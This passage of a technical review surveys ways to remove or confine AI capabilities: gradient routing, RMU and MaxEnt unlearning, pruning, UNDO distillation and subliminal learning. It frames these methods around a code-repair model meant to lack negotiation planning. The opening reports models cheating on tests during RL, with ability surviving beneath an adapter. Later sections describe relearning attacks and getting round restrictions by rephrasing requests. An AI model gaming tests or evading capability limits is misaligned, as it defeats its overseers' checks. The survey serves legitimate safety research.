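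Absorption may have had little to do with this. Fake tests already earned the full reward, so training put no pressure on the model to find tricks that the monitor would miss. Ward and colleagues describe their evidence for absorption as weak, and in some exploratory tests they did not find the clear difference in gradients that Shilov and colleagues reported.

They also imitated RL's result by fine-tuning a model with 32 billion weights on coding sessions, half of which involved cheating. They then told the finished model to cheat on 99 new tasks. It never did, while the original model cheated on about 30%. The training changed what the model was inclined to do, but the original weights were unchanged underneath the adapter, so the ability to cheat almost certainly remained. A code model treated this way might never try to negotiate, but anyone with the weights could remove the remaining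 adapter and ask it again.

### Where planning would form

In GRAM, the shared parts learn from all of the core data. Any skill the model practices on that data will therefore form in the shared parts, which developers can't delete without destroying the model. The core data in the main experiment included 13.4 billion tokens of web text and 2.4 billion of code, compared with 40 million for each removable domain. If web text and code involve a lot of planning, most of the model's planning skill will be in the shared parts and will remain after every removable module is deleted.

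The module for specialised code, for example, covers only Lisp, which Roland and colleagues chose to stand in for a company's private code. The core learned from 60 times as much code in other languages. Deleting the module should remove Lisp's vocabulary and conventions, but it can't remove what Lisp shares with Python, such as functions or the idea of breaking a problem into smaller ones. Roland and colleagues intended this, and it would suit a user who wants a general programmer without access to a private codebase. They report that the compute ratio on Lisp climbs to about 1 as they turn the module up from off to fully on, but they did not test whether the model can still work out what a Lisp program does without the module.

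Marosi and Antal's filtering experiment gives some idea of how much a core can supply. They trained a 7-billion-weight model on text from which they had removed 97% of the documents about Rust, another programming language. When they asked it for short Rust functions, 18% of its attempts compiled, compared with 45% for an unfiltered model. (A program that compiles may still do the wrong thing.) After they put the Rust documents back, the model closed half of its gap in predicting Rust terms with only 2.1% of the tokens the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch. Some of the 18% must come from the Rust that remained, but the speed of the recovery suggests that the model already had most of what it needed to program in Rust.

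One of GRAM's removable story topics was deadlines, the closest the experiments come to planning. Roland and colleagues show how a small model continues a story about a boy who has ten minutes to light his fireworks. Without the deadline module, the continuation drops the time limit, but the boy still sets up his firework in the yard and wonders what will happen if it explodes. This is a single example from a tiny model, but deleting the module seems to have removed the theme of deadlines and left a character who still prepares for something and worries about the consequences.

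The scores can't settle the matter, because Roland and colleagues measure only how well their models predict text, which is a poor guide to planning skill. They also name entangled capabilities as a limit on any method of this kind, and they don't know whether instruction tuning or RL would preserve or erode the separation between modules. The company's model would need both kinds of training. If RL on debugging could change the shared weights, it would train planning into them, and the company can't remove those weights.

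### Could planning have its own module?

Some of the researchers who developed gradient routing hope to apply it to much more than virology. They imagine a physics assistant that learns from the whole internet but knows nothing about human society or computer security. Because no one could label every sentence that reveals something about people, they hope a developer could route a few central concepts and rely on absorption to capture the rest. They would also like to route abstract abilities such as reasoning, perhaps with a classifier that decides how strongly to route each token.

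Absorption makes this more promising than a planning filter. The company could label campaign strategies, auction bids and explained offers and route them to a large module, which might also absorb the planning in recipes and detective novels. It may not, because a recipe and an auction have almost no words in common, whereas virology papers share a vocabulary that a module can learn to respond to. Cloud and colleagues say that how to choose data for localising a broad capability is an open problem.

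Suppose gradient routing worked, and all of the model's planning ended up in one module. The developer of a translation system could simply delete the module. The company could not, because its model needs to plan code repairs, and the module it keeps for debugging would also be available when a user pastes in a briefing about a deal. The company could have its software switch the module on only for code, but the model would still have the skill, and a user could get around the restriction by writing the negotiation as a Python program.

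A better design would have two planning modules, one that learns from debugging and one that learns from every other kind of planning. The company would keep the first and delete the second. This arrangement worked on the grid, but GRAM's design works against it. With $p_{\text{cr}}$ at 0.2, each module in the main experiment also learned from nearly 800 million tokens of general text, several times as much as from its own domain. A debugging module trained this way would also get plenty of practice on recipes and detective novels. The company could set $p_{\text{cr}}$ to 0, but in the tests on stories, the core score with that setting dropped from 0.98 to 0.87 whenever a module was on, and the company's module would always be on.

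Even a module that had learned only from debugging might plan deals well if what it learned was general enough. A very small experiment by Cloud and colleagues offers some hope of preventing this. They trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into a short list of numbers and then redraw them. A network trained only on the digits 5–9 can also redraw 0–4 quite accurately, which is a simple form of carry-over. When Cloud and colleagues trained on all ten digits, they routed 0–4 to one half of the list and 5–9 to the other, and added a penalty for large numbers in the list. The half for 5–9 ended up with almost no information that another network could use to redraw a 0 or a 3.

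The penalty was probably responsible for much of the effect, since it rewards each half for staying close to zero on digits it doesn't help redraw. The company could do the equivalent by running its debugging module on thousands of negotiations and training it to contribute nothing to them. Roland and colleagues' modules have no such training. After such training, it would also be unclear whether the module had become unable to plan deals or had only learned to recognise them and contribute nothing. In the second case, it would probably start planning deals again after a little retraining.

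## Removing capabilities from a trained model

Filtering and gradient routing only help a company that pretrains its own model. A company that starts from a finished general model can try unlearning instead. Most unlearning methods minimise a sum of two losses, one for the forget set and one for the retain set:

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much weight training gives to preserving the rest of the model. In the simplest method, gradient ascent, $L_{\text{forget}}$ is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed, so training makes the model worse at predicting the forget set. That loss has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering the probability of the right words long after the model has stopped producing them, and the damage spreads to the rest of the model. Two newer methods, RMU and MaxEnt, give training a definite target instead.

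### Scrambled representations and flattened guesses

RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which also introduced the weapons questions that O'Brien and colleagues later had to repair. It acts on the output of one layer partway through the network:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{F}} \lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{R}} \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2$$

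Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the layer's output for a token of text $x$, and $h_0(x)$ is the same layer's output in a frozen copy of the original model. The builder draws a random direction $u$ once, scales it to length 1, and chooses $c$, the length of the target. The layer is trained to keep its original outputs on the retain set and to produce the same meaningless vector for every token in the forget set, which leaves the later layers with nothing to base a prediction on. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) finds that this works when $c$ is larger than the usual length of the original outputs.

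In the WMDP experiments, changing three layers was enough. The retain set was Wikipedia text, because text too similar to the forget set tended to reteach the model what it had just unlearned. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) proposes a gentler alternative, which removes from the layer's output only the information about the next token.

MaxEnt works on the model's final answers. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, train the model to guess on the forget set, giving each of the $K$ tokens in its vocabulary the same probability. For each position in the text, the loss is the distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the model's probabilities $P$ and the uniform distribution $U$:

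$$\text{KL}(P \,\Vert\, U) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log \frac{p_i}{1/K} = \log K - H(P), \qquad H(P) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

$H(P)$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so minimising this loss maximises entropy. The loss can't fall below zero, which keeps training from diverging as it does in gradient ascent. On the retain set, MaxEnt uses the ordinary training loss.

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, all cities, and the model gives Paris a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. With logarithms to base 2, the MaxEnt loss is about 1.76. Gradient ascent could push the model to give Rome a probability of 100%, which would raise the MaxEnt loss to 2. The loss falls to 0 only when each city has a probability of 25%. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) also argues that methods that only lower the probability of the right token can leave the model confident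 in a wrong one. Its method saves computation by flattening the probabilities of only the most likely tokens.

Yuan and colleagues chose guessing as the target partly because nobody can predict how a model that had never seen the forget set would answer. They examined one such model, which had learned about some invented authors but not others. It made up plausible answers to 74% of the questions about the authors it hadn't learned about.

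### What else the model loses

Unlearning a few facts can damage unrelated skills. Yuan and colleagues made Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn its answers to 20 questions about each of 20 real people, then tested it on other subjects. In the table, forgetting is scored from 0 to 1, and the other columns give the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Forgetting | School maths | Trivia | Broad knowledge |
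|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 75.5 | 51.1 | 63.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.90 | 27.1 | 7.4 | 58.8 |
| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | 0.68 | 69.3 | 0.0 | 53.5 |
| Training to answer "I don't know" | 0.82 | 74.5 | 24.8 | 62.5 |
| MaxEnt | 0.93 | 69.5 | 48.5 | 62.5 |

NPO is a form of gradient ascent that adjusts its step size as the unwanted answers become less likely. Gradient ascent lowered the model's maths score by nearly two thirds, even when combined with training on a retain set. MaxEnt made the model forget more and lowered its maths score by six points. The model trained to say "I don't know" kept its maths ability but also stopped answering questions about people it should have remembered.

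The damage can be worse in models that write out long reasoning before answering. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) used RMU and NPO to try to remove hazardous knowledge from such models. Both methods substantially lowered scores on hard maths and science questions, and NPO reduced them to zero on all three tests. The written reasoning could also still contain sensitive information that the final answer no longer gave.

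### Why a low score doesn't mean removal

RMU and MaxEnt both measure what the network does with forget-set text rather than what its weights contain, so training can succeed by teaching the network to recognise the subject and then spoil its own output. There is some evidence that RMU does this. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that much of RMU's effect comes from noise that the network adds once it detects a hazardous context.

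Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave this question a precise form. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, and let $U(\theta)$ be the weights after unlearning. The information has gone only if the mutual information between them is zero:

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

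In other words, if the true answer had been 1949, the unlearned weights should be no different. Nobody can check this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on four fifths of the facts targeted for removal and tested them on the remaining fifth. Kaleem later used a similar design for birth cities. After unlearning with RMU, gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, the models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Recovery was often high even when the builder made no attempt to preserve other abilities, so the retain set does not explain why the facts remained.

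Facts that a model had learned in a short round of fine-tuning were easier to remove. For two of the three methods, less than 35% of the accuracy on invented birthdays came back. Many unlearning tests use such invented facts, so they may make a method look effective even if it would fail on knowledge from pretraining.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested the best target available, the outputs of a model that had never learned the unwanted material. They trained a small model that knew English and Korean to match the outputs of one trained only on English, until the two were almost indistinguishable. When they then trained both on Korean text, the model that had originally known Korean improved much faster. Matching the outputs had left the ability in the weights, so no objective based only on outputs can guarantee removal.

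Roland and colleagues found the same weakness in MaxEnt. In their model with 800 million weights, MaxEnt greatly reduced performance on the excluded domains, but brief retraining in the relearning test restored most of it. They had tuned MaxEnt separately for each combination of domains, so poor settings probably don't explain the recovery. On children's stories, the compute ratio for removed topics rose from 0.84 after MaxEnt to 0.98 after retraining, close to that of a model trained on everything. For models that had never seen the topics, the same retraining raised the ratio only from 0.78 to 0.87.

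Recovery may not require an attacker with the right data. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless, unrelated text restored hazardous knowledge. But O'Brien and colleagues could not restore knowledge in their filtered models this way. *Leak@k* (2025) reports that unlearned content also resurfaces when a model samples its answers, as chatbots usually do, instead of always choosing the most likely token. One method it tests adds a term that lowers entropy, the opposite of MaxEnt, so that repeated sampling produces fewer different answers.

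A layer's outputs vary far more along some directions than others. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that later training can easily undo RMU because RMU mostly changes the outputs along these dominant directions. The paper's variant removes the dominant directions from the layer's output before computing the forget loss, so that unlearning acts on the minor ones. This might make relearning slower, but the method still starts from a network that contains the capability.

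### Attempts to unlearn a skill

Most of this evidence concerns facts, and fewer people have tried to remove skills from models. Deeb and Roger note that their test can't cover a capability such as coding, where practice on some tasks helps with others. They also replaced the WMDP questions with a filtered set, partly because some of the originals tested skill.

Arithmetic provides the cleanest case. Lee and colleagues trained a small model on all four operations, then tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. MaxEnt brought accuracy on the unwanted operations down to 1.3%, with 80% on the wanted ones. RMU did worse on both, at 6.8% and 62%. The unwanted operations then came back quickly with retraining, much faster than a model that had never practised them could learn them. (Training a fresh network on the unlearned model's outputs made the removal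 last much longer.)

*Reveal and Release* (2025) tried to remove a model's Python coding ability while keeping its school maths. The two are hard to separate because, according to earlier work, they use overlapping neurons. The forget set was the model's own answers to programming problems. After unlearning, the model solved none of the problems in a strict version of the coding test on its first attempt, but it kept its maths ability. The zero score could mean that the model lost the ability to work out a program, or that it learned to respond to programming requests with something other than a working program.

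Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, used an existing pruning method to try to separate the same two skills in four models. It could remove maths and leave coding fairly intact, but when they used it to remove coding and keep maths, the models produced nonsense, even after losing only 0.01% of their neurons. Li and colleagues suspect that the two skills share neurons, which agrees with the overlap that Han and colleagues measured among formal tasks. If so, a method that reduces coding performance to zero without harming maths may well change when the model uses those neurons, not the neurons themselves.

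The method that Li and colleagues recommend makes no attempt at removal. They run the model on examples of the unwanted skill and record the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each neuron's activation $v_i$. A new request counts as an example of that skill if every neuron falls within a certain distance of its mean:

$$|v_i - \mu_i| < \alpha \sigma_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

In one model, a box with $\alpha$ between 15 and 20 contained all the maths questions and none of the coding questions. If a request falls inside the box, the software stops the model and prints a message that the query is invalid. In most of the tests, performance on the unwanted skill fell by over 80%, and performance on everything else fell by less than 10%. These are excellent results for a request filter, but they don't show that the skill has been removed, because the weights are unchanged and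 anyone who has them can run the model without the check.

Li and colleagues also tested a method that alters the activations of individual neurons while the model runs. It could suppress English, Spanish or Hindi without much harm to other languages, but suppressing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also damaged at least one other language.

### Planning under RMU

No one appears to have published an attempt to make a model unlearn planning. The closest result is that models meant to forget about weapons accidentally lost reasoning ability as well, and not just in one domain.

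Suppose the company tried RMU with negotiation transcripts as the forget set and debugging sessions as the retain set. The retain loss penalizes changes to the chosen layer's output on debugging sessions, which protects whatever calculation the model uses there to plan a repair. If the model plans deals with the same calculation, training can't destroy it without raising the retain loss. But training can lower both losses by using a difference between the two sets, and the obvious one is subject matter, such as prices, contracts and delivery dates. The model would probably learn to scramble the layer's output wherever these appear.

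The advantage of such a model over a filtered one is that, like the models O'Brien and colleagues treated after training, it might be unable to use a pasted briefing. The briefing would be full of the words that trigger the scrambling. A user might still get round this by restating the deal as a game or a program. The further the wording moves from the transcripts in the forget set, the less reason there is to expect the unlearning to work.

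### Harmless parts, harmful whole

Even perfect removal of the forget set might not remove the capability. Barez and colleagues argue that knowledge tends to be localised, whereas capabilities emerge when a model combines many pieces of knowledge, often from different domains. A model that can no longer give a particular route for making a chemical may derive another, possibly harder to detect, from the general chemistry it retains. Similarly, a model that has lost the ability to write security exploits may regain it from basic programming concepts. Siddiqui and colleagues raise the same problem for data filtering, since a model may derive harmful information from benign text.

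Barez and colleagues support this claim with examples rather than an experiment, and it won't apply equally to every subject. As Drexler argued, nobody can rederive the vocabulary of a language, and the same is true of a person's address or the terms of a particular contract. But a synthesis route or an exploit follows at least partly from general principles. The risk also depends on how well the model plans, since the harmless parts have to be put in the right order. *The WMDP Benchmark* notes that a model with plenty of hazardous knowledge may lack the reasoning to combine it into the steps needed for a weapon. Removing facts therefore protects less when the remaining model plans well, which a code-repair model has to do.

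Almost all the skills that make up negotiation are harmless, and a coding assistant that talks to customers already needs most of them. The company could make the model unlearn every transcript of a deal, and the model would still have each of those skills.

Removing dangerous capabilities can also remove knowledge the model needs. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid them, which would be a serious fault in a system that writes patches.

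### When a builder should use it

Unlearning is adequate for removing facts from a model that nobody outside the company can retrain. Barez and colleagues consider privacy its most viable use, because a deletion request specifies which data to remove. If a hosted code model has memorised a former employee's home address, MaxEnt is a reasonable way to stop it from revealing the address, and is far cheaper than pretraining again.

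The company should do its unlearning after all supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, since even unrelated training can restore the removed material. It should then sample many answers to each question, check the model's reasoning as well as its final answers, and rerun its coding and reasoning tests. If deletion requests keep arriving, each round starts from a model that earlier rounds have damaged. When Yuan and colleagues removed fictional authors in repeated small batches, most methods eventually left the model almost useless for questions about the other authors and general facts it should have kept, but MaxEnt did not.

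Unlearning is inadequate if the company publishes the model's weights or lets customers fine-tune the model through an online service. In those cases the company should filter the facts out of the pretraining data, or choose a base model whose developer has done so.

RMU is also the wrong tool for removing a skill that the retain set depends on. If the company hosts its code model privately, RMU on negotiation transcripts might still deter casual users, and it takes little effort to try. The company should tell its customers that the model responds badly to requests that look like deals, and should assume that the model can still plan a deal.

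## Distilling and pruning a general model into a specialist

The company could make a smaller network from the general model, keeping only what code repair needs, instead of keeping the whole network and trying to make it unlearn negotiation. In distillation, a student model learns to copy the general model's predictions about code. In pruning, the company deletes parts of the general model and retrains what is left on code. Developers already use distillation to cut running costs, so a company that plans to shrink its model anyway would pay little extra for any narrowing that results.

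### Copying a teacher's predictions

At every position in a text, the teacher and the student each give a probability to every token that could come next. The student's loss is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, the same measure that MaxEnt uses to compare a model's guesses with uniform ones:

$$\text{KL}(P_T \,\Vert\, P_S) = \sum_i P_T(i) \log \frac{P_T(i)}{P_S(i)}$$

Here $P_T(i)$ and $P_S(i)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $i$. Suppose that only three words could follow "The test":

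| Next word | Teacher | Student | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| failed | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) = 0.39 |
| passed | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.2) = 0 |
| crashed | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = −0.14 |

The total is 0.25. Training reduces it by moving probability from "crashed" to "failed", and it reaches 0 when the student gives every word the same probability as the teacher does. A student trained on the text alone would learn only which word came next, while one trained on the teacher's probabilities also learns that "passed" was twice as likely as "crashed".

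To make a specialist, the company would compute this loss only on code. The loss doesn't penalize ability in other subjects. A student that starts from random weights will learn only what it needs to match the teacher on code, but one that starts as a general model will keep its other abilities unless the training happens to damage them.

### Deleting what the task does not need

Pruning begins by measuring how much the wanted task depends on each part of the network. Michaud and colleagues give each neuron $g$ an ablation score, which is the change in the average loss on the wanted data when they delete that neuron:

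$$s_g = \left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta) - L(\theta_g^*)\right]\right|$$

The network's weights are $\theta$, and $\theta_g^*$ is the same set with the neuron's weights at zero. Suppose a network has a loss of 1.30 on Python. If the loss rises to 1.31 without neuron A and to 1.90 without neuron B, their scores are 0.01 and 0.60, so A goes first. For large models, the researchers estimate the scores from the gradient, much as Han and colleagues did with patching. If $w$ runs over the neuron's weights, the estimate is

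$$s_g \approx \left|\sum_{w \in g} w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right|$$

A neuron that the model uses only for negotiation would score close to zero on code, so pruning would delete it early. Neurons that the model uses for both would score high and stay, so pruning by these scores can remove deal planning only where the model does it with neurons that code repair doesn't need.

Networks tend to spread each task over many neurons, which leaves few that are safe to delete. Michaud and colleagues try to gather the wanted task into fewer neurons by training further with a group-lasso penalty:

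$$L(\theta) + \lambda \sum_g \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

The square root is the length of neuron $g$'s list of weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron with weights 3 and 4 has length 5, and one with weights 0.3 and 0.4 has length 0.5. The penalty shortens both at the same rate. If nothing pushes back, by the time the first has shrunk to 4.5, the second has reached exactly 0 and the builder can delete it. Neurons that matter for the wanted task survive because shrinking them raises the ordinary loss. (A penalty on the squared weights would shrink each neuron in proportion to its size, so small neurons would become smaller but never vanish.)

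### Two parity tasks in one network

Michaud and colleagues first pruned small networks that had learned two families of parity tasks. Each family had three simple tasks and a composite of all three. The families used different input bits, so they shared no subject matter, but both required the network to tell odd from even. The researchers wanted each network to keep its ability to do one composite task and lose its ability to do the other.

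Pruning alone quickly reduced performance on the wanted task. Training on that task for another 1,000 steps recovered much of the loss. That is too few steps to learn the task from scratch, so some of the mechanisms for it must have survived pruning. Some of the mechanisms for the unwanted task survived too. Even after the researchers had deleted as many neurons as they could without losing the wanted task, a little retraining often restored part of the network's ability to do the unwanted one. The outcome depended heavily on the network's random starting weights, and in some networks pruning removed that ability permanently.

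Group lasso worked much better. After 10,000 steps of training on the wanted task with the penalty, the researchers could delete more neurons without harm, and a short retraining no longer restored the unwanted task, regardless of how many neurons they had pruned. This suggests that the penalised training removed most of the unwanted ability before pruning.

The result is encouraging because the network kept one use of parity and lost another. But each family probably had its own copy of the calculation, since each read its own bits. A network would be less likely to keep separate copies for two domains written in the same English.

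### Even digits and Python

The next test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the target task was to classify only the even ones. The general model had two layers of 1,200 neurons and classified 98.7% of all digits correctly. Michaud and colleagues then looked for the smallest network, and the least training data, that would reach 97% on even digits. Pruning beat both distillation and training from scratch. Aggressive pruning could reach 97% with fewer than 25 neurons, which the other methods could not do reliably. Pruning often worked best when they cut the network down quickly, let its accuracy collapse, and then retrained it.

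They also specialised a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to predict Python code. Pruning followed by retraining on Python again needed less data for a given size and loss than training a new network, with or without a larger Llama model as its teacher. This time, simply deleting neurons and retraining was more efficient than using group lasso. The comparison counts only the new data, although the pruned model also benefited from Llama's original pretraining. That pretraining costs the company nothing if somebody else has already released the model.

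These results are good evidence for pruning if a company wants a cheap Python model, but they don't show that the pruned model is narrow. Michaud and colleagues did not test the digit networks on odd digits or the language models on anything except Python, and they list this among the paper's limitations. A pruned model that predicts Python well might have lost all its other abilities, or it might still have some of them, such as negotiating reasonably well.

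### No sign of a Python region

Michaud and colleagues compared pruning a model by score with pruning it at random. Pruning by score was better at first, but the gap closed during retraining. In one run, they removed half the neurons and a fifth of the dimensions (the positions in the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next). When the model pruned by score had recovered the original loss of about 1.3, the randomly pruned one had a loss of 1.301. If the model kept Python in its own region, sparing that region should have worked much better than pruning at random.

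Poor scores may explain part of this. For neurons, the gradient estimate correlated fairly well with the true effect of deletion (0.80 on a logarithmic scale). For the dimensions the correlation was only 0.05, so choosing them by score was already close to choosing at random. Retraining could also rebuild a Python region that random pruning had damaged. Even so, the result is consistent with features being spread widely across the network. Michaud and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't seem to divide into Python and non-Python neurons, or at least that their scores don't reveal such a division.

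This matters for the company because random deletion cannot target negotiation. If random pruning gives an equally good Python model, then any other abilities the model loses depend on its smaller size and on forgetting during retraining, and neither singles out planning. The company could try scoring each neuron on deals as well as on code, and deleting those that matter only for deals. It would still have to keep the neurons used to plan both code and deals.

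### A fresh student for an unlearned teacher

Unlike pruning, distillation can start with a network of random weights, which has no hidden capabilities to recover. Lee and colleagues trained a model that knew Korean to imitate an English-only model, but it still relearned Korean quickly afterward. When they gave a network with random weights the same training, it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

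Companies rarely have a teacher that completely lacks the unwanted abilities, so Lee and colleagues started with models that had undergone ordinary unlearning. They used gradient ascent, MaxEnt and RMU to suppress Korean in one model and multiplication and division in another, then distilled each result into a randomly initialized network with the same architecture. The students kept the wanted abilities and, when retrained on the unwanted ones, relearned them much more slowly than their teachers did. In some cases they were nearly as slow as a model whose training data had excluded the unwanted material. The unwanted ability remained in the teacher's weights but no longer affected its predictions, so a student trained to match those predictions learned little of it.

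Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining. To save compute, Lee and colleagues damage the unlearned model instead of discarding it, and distil it into its own damaged copy. They call this procedure UNDO, for "Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs". The middle step mixes the unlearned weights with random noise $N$:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

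With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.50 with a noise value of −0.20 becomes 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.06 × (−0.20) = 0.188. Most of the change comes from shrinking the weight, and shrinking alone ($\beta = 0$) can also work. The damaged copy then learns from the undamaged one until it has regained 95% of the wanted performance or made one pass through the pretraining data.

Damaging the model more makes the removal last longer, but the repair then takes more compute. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as perfect data filtering did, while using 60% to 80% of the compute needed to retrain from scratch. It needed labels on only 0.01% of the pretraining data, because the builder has to label only the data used for unlearning. UNDO still takes far more compute than a short run of RMU.

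The results were weaker on the WMDP questions about weapons. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, and tested it against seven ways of relearning. It made both MaxEnt and RMU more resistant, on biology and on cybersecurity. But the model also lost about five points on a broad exam, and once they took that into account, UNDO was roughly level with other methods. More damage would have made the removal last longer, but the model could not recover from it:

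| Damage ($\alpha$) | Exam score after distillation |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

The exam has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. Lee and colleagues blame too little training, which is plausible, since they distilled on 300 million tokens and Google had pretrained the model on 2 trillion. A large developer could train on far more tokens, but this experiment doesn't show how well the method would then work.

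The arithmetic result is more relevant to planning because multiplication, like planning, is a skill. But a network can add without knowing how to multiply, so the teacher could demonstrate addition without revealing multiplication. A teacher that had unlearned negotiation but still repaired code, however, would show its student how to plan in every debugging session.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

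A student can also learn things from a teacher that the training text never mentions. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the set-up in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A teacher instructed to love cats continues lists of random three-digit numbers, and a program discards any answer that contains anything but numbers. A student trains on about 10,000 of the remaining answers without seeing the instruction, and afterwards it names the cat as its favourite animal more often than before.

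The original explanation is that when the teacher and student start with the same weights, training the student to produce numbers more like the teacher's also tends to move its weights towards the teacher's, so the student acquires the fondness for cats too. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started with different weights.

Later experiments have given conflicting results about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the size of the LoRA adapter and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, but in only 13% without it, compared with 9% before training. In *Subliminal Steering*, however, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) gave the teacher its preference by adding a direction to its activations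 instead of writing a prompt. The preference then passed to the student even when they trained all its weights. So did whole phrases, such as a claim that AI is superior to humans, though the student still rarely produced them.

Shared starting weights help but aren't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained students on numbers generated by many small teachers. When student and teacher began as the same model, 97% of the students ended up with a stronger preference for the animal than any control student, typically by 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% did, typically by less than one point. The advantage of shared weights largely disappeared when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its numbers. A company would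 probably distill from full probabilities, since the student learns more per token.

All these traits are preferences or opinions, such as liking wolves, which a model can express without learning a new skill. None of these experiments shows a student learning a skill such as negotiation from lists of numbers. Lee and colleagues' randomly initialized students were also trained on the teacher's full probabilities, and they gained little or no head start in learning Korean. For a builder of narrow systems, subliminal learning is mainly a risk to the specialist's behavior. If the general teacher has a bad habit, removing every mention of it from the training text may not keep the specialist from picking it up.

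### Students tested outside their lessons

Planning has a more obvious way to reach the student, because it appears openly in the teacher's reasoning about code. Several studies from 2026 tested whether reasoning learned this way stays in its domain. Most used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher gives its probabilities for each next token. This corrects the student where it goes wrong. The usual loss is the reverse KL divergence, $\text{KL}(P_S \,\Vert\, P_T)$, which weights each disagreement by the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's.

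Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, distilled reasoning models on maths problems alone and then tested them on code. When the teacher and student came from the same base model, the student came close to the teacher's level on code, almost as if it had been trained on coding problems. Distilling on code or science problems likewise improved maths. Problems that the teacher never solved were as useful as those it always solved, which suggests that the student learned a way of working rather than a set of answers.

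Weaknesses also transferred across domains. One teacher was better at maths but worse at science than its student, and distilling from it on maths prompts lowered the student's science score. The company could therefore choose a teacher that repairs code well and negotiates badly. The student would probably move towards the teacher's level in both, although a lower score could again mean that the skill was only dormant.

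Students changed less outside the trained domain when their teacher came from a different base model. They also learned less from it within that domain, sometimes less than from a weaker teacher of their own family. Li and colleagues also gave each student two teachers, one for maths prompts and another for science and instructions. The student's scores in every domain moved towards those of whichever teacher had the larger share of the prompts. The researchers warn developers not to treat sorting prompts by domain as a capability or safety boundary.

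Other results also suggest that training on one domain does not reliably narrow a model, though the effects vary. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* reports that distillation on maths alone raised a student's score on hard science questions from 38.9% to 56.5%. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), students that had practised long tasks with an adviser also improved, without the adviser, on two sets of software tasks outside their training collection. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) found that specialist models always improved in their own domain but had mixed results in others. In *Projected Distillation* (2026), a student trained on maths stayed within a few points of its original score on a coding test.

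These students already had general abilities before distillation. Their results show that distillation fails to confine an existing model, but are weaker evidence about a model that starts from random weights and sees only code. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) did use distillation during pretraining, and found that it improved predictions on unfamiliar kinds of text more easily than on the kind in the training data, but that training text was broad. The students that Michaud and colleagues distilled on Python would have been a good test if anyone had evaluated them on other subjects.

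### Skill passes more easily than facts

Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, separated skills from knowledge with an artificial task. Each fact is an entry in a table of random digits, so a model can only learn it by memorising it. The skill is combining entries in the right order. The steps can form a chain, where each step uses the result of the one before, or a tree, where the model has to work out one branch and remember the result while it works out another, then join them.

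The students knew 20 tables and could follow chains. One teacher also knew five more tables, and another could also solve trees. For Qwen3-4B, the results were as follows, with the percentage of correct answers in the last two columns:

| What the teacher could add | Loss | New facts | Trees of an unseen shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (student before lessons) | None | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Facts | Reverse KL | 10.9 | 0.7 |
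| Facts | Forward KL | 54.1 | 0.5 |
| Skill | Reverse KL | 0.1 | 76.8 |
| Skill | Forward KL | 0.1 | 76.4 |

The three-word example uses forward KL. The student learned the skill with either loss and could apply it to trees of a shape that neither it nor the teacher had trained on. It learned facts well only with forward KL.

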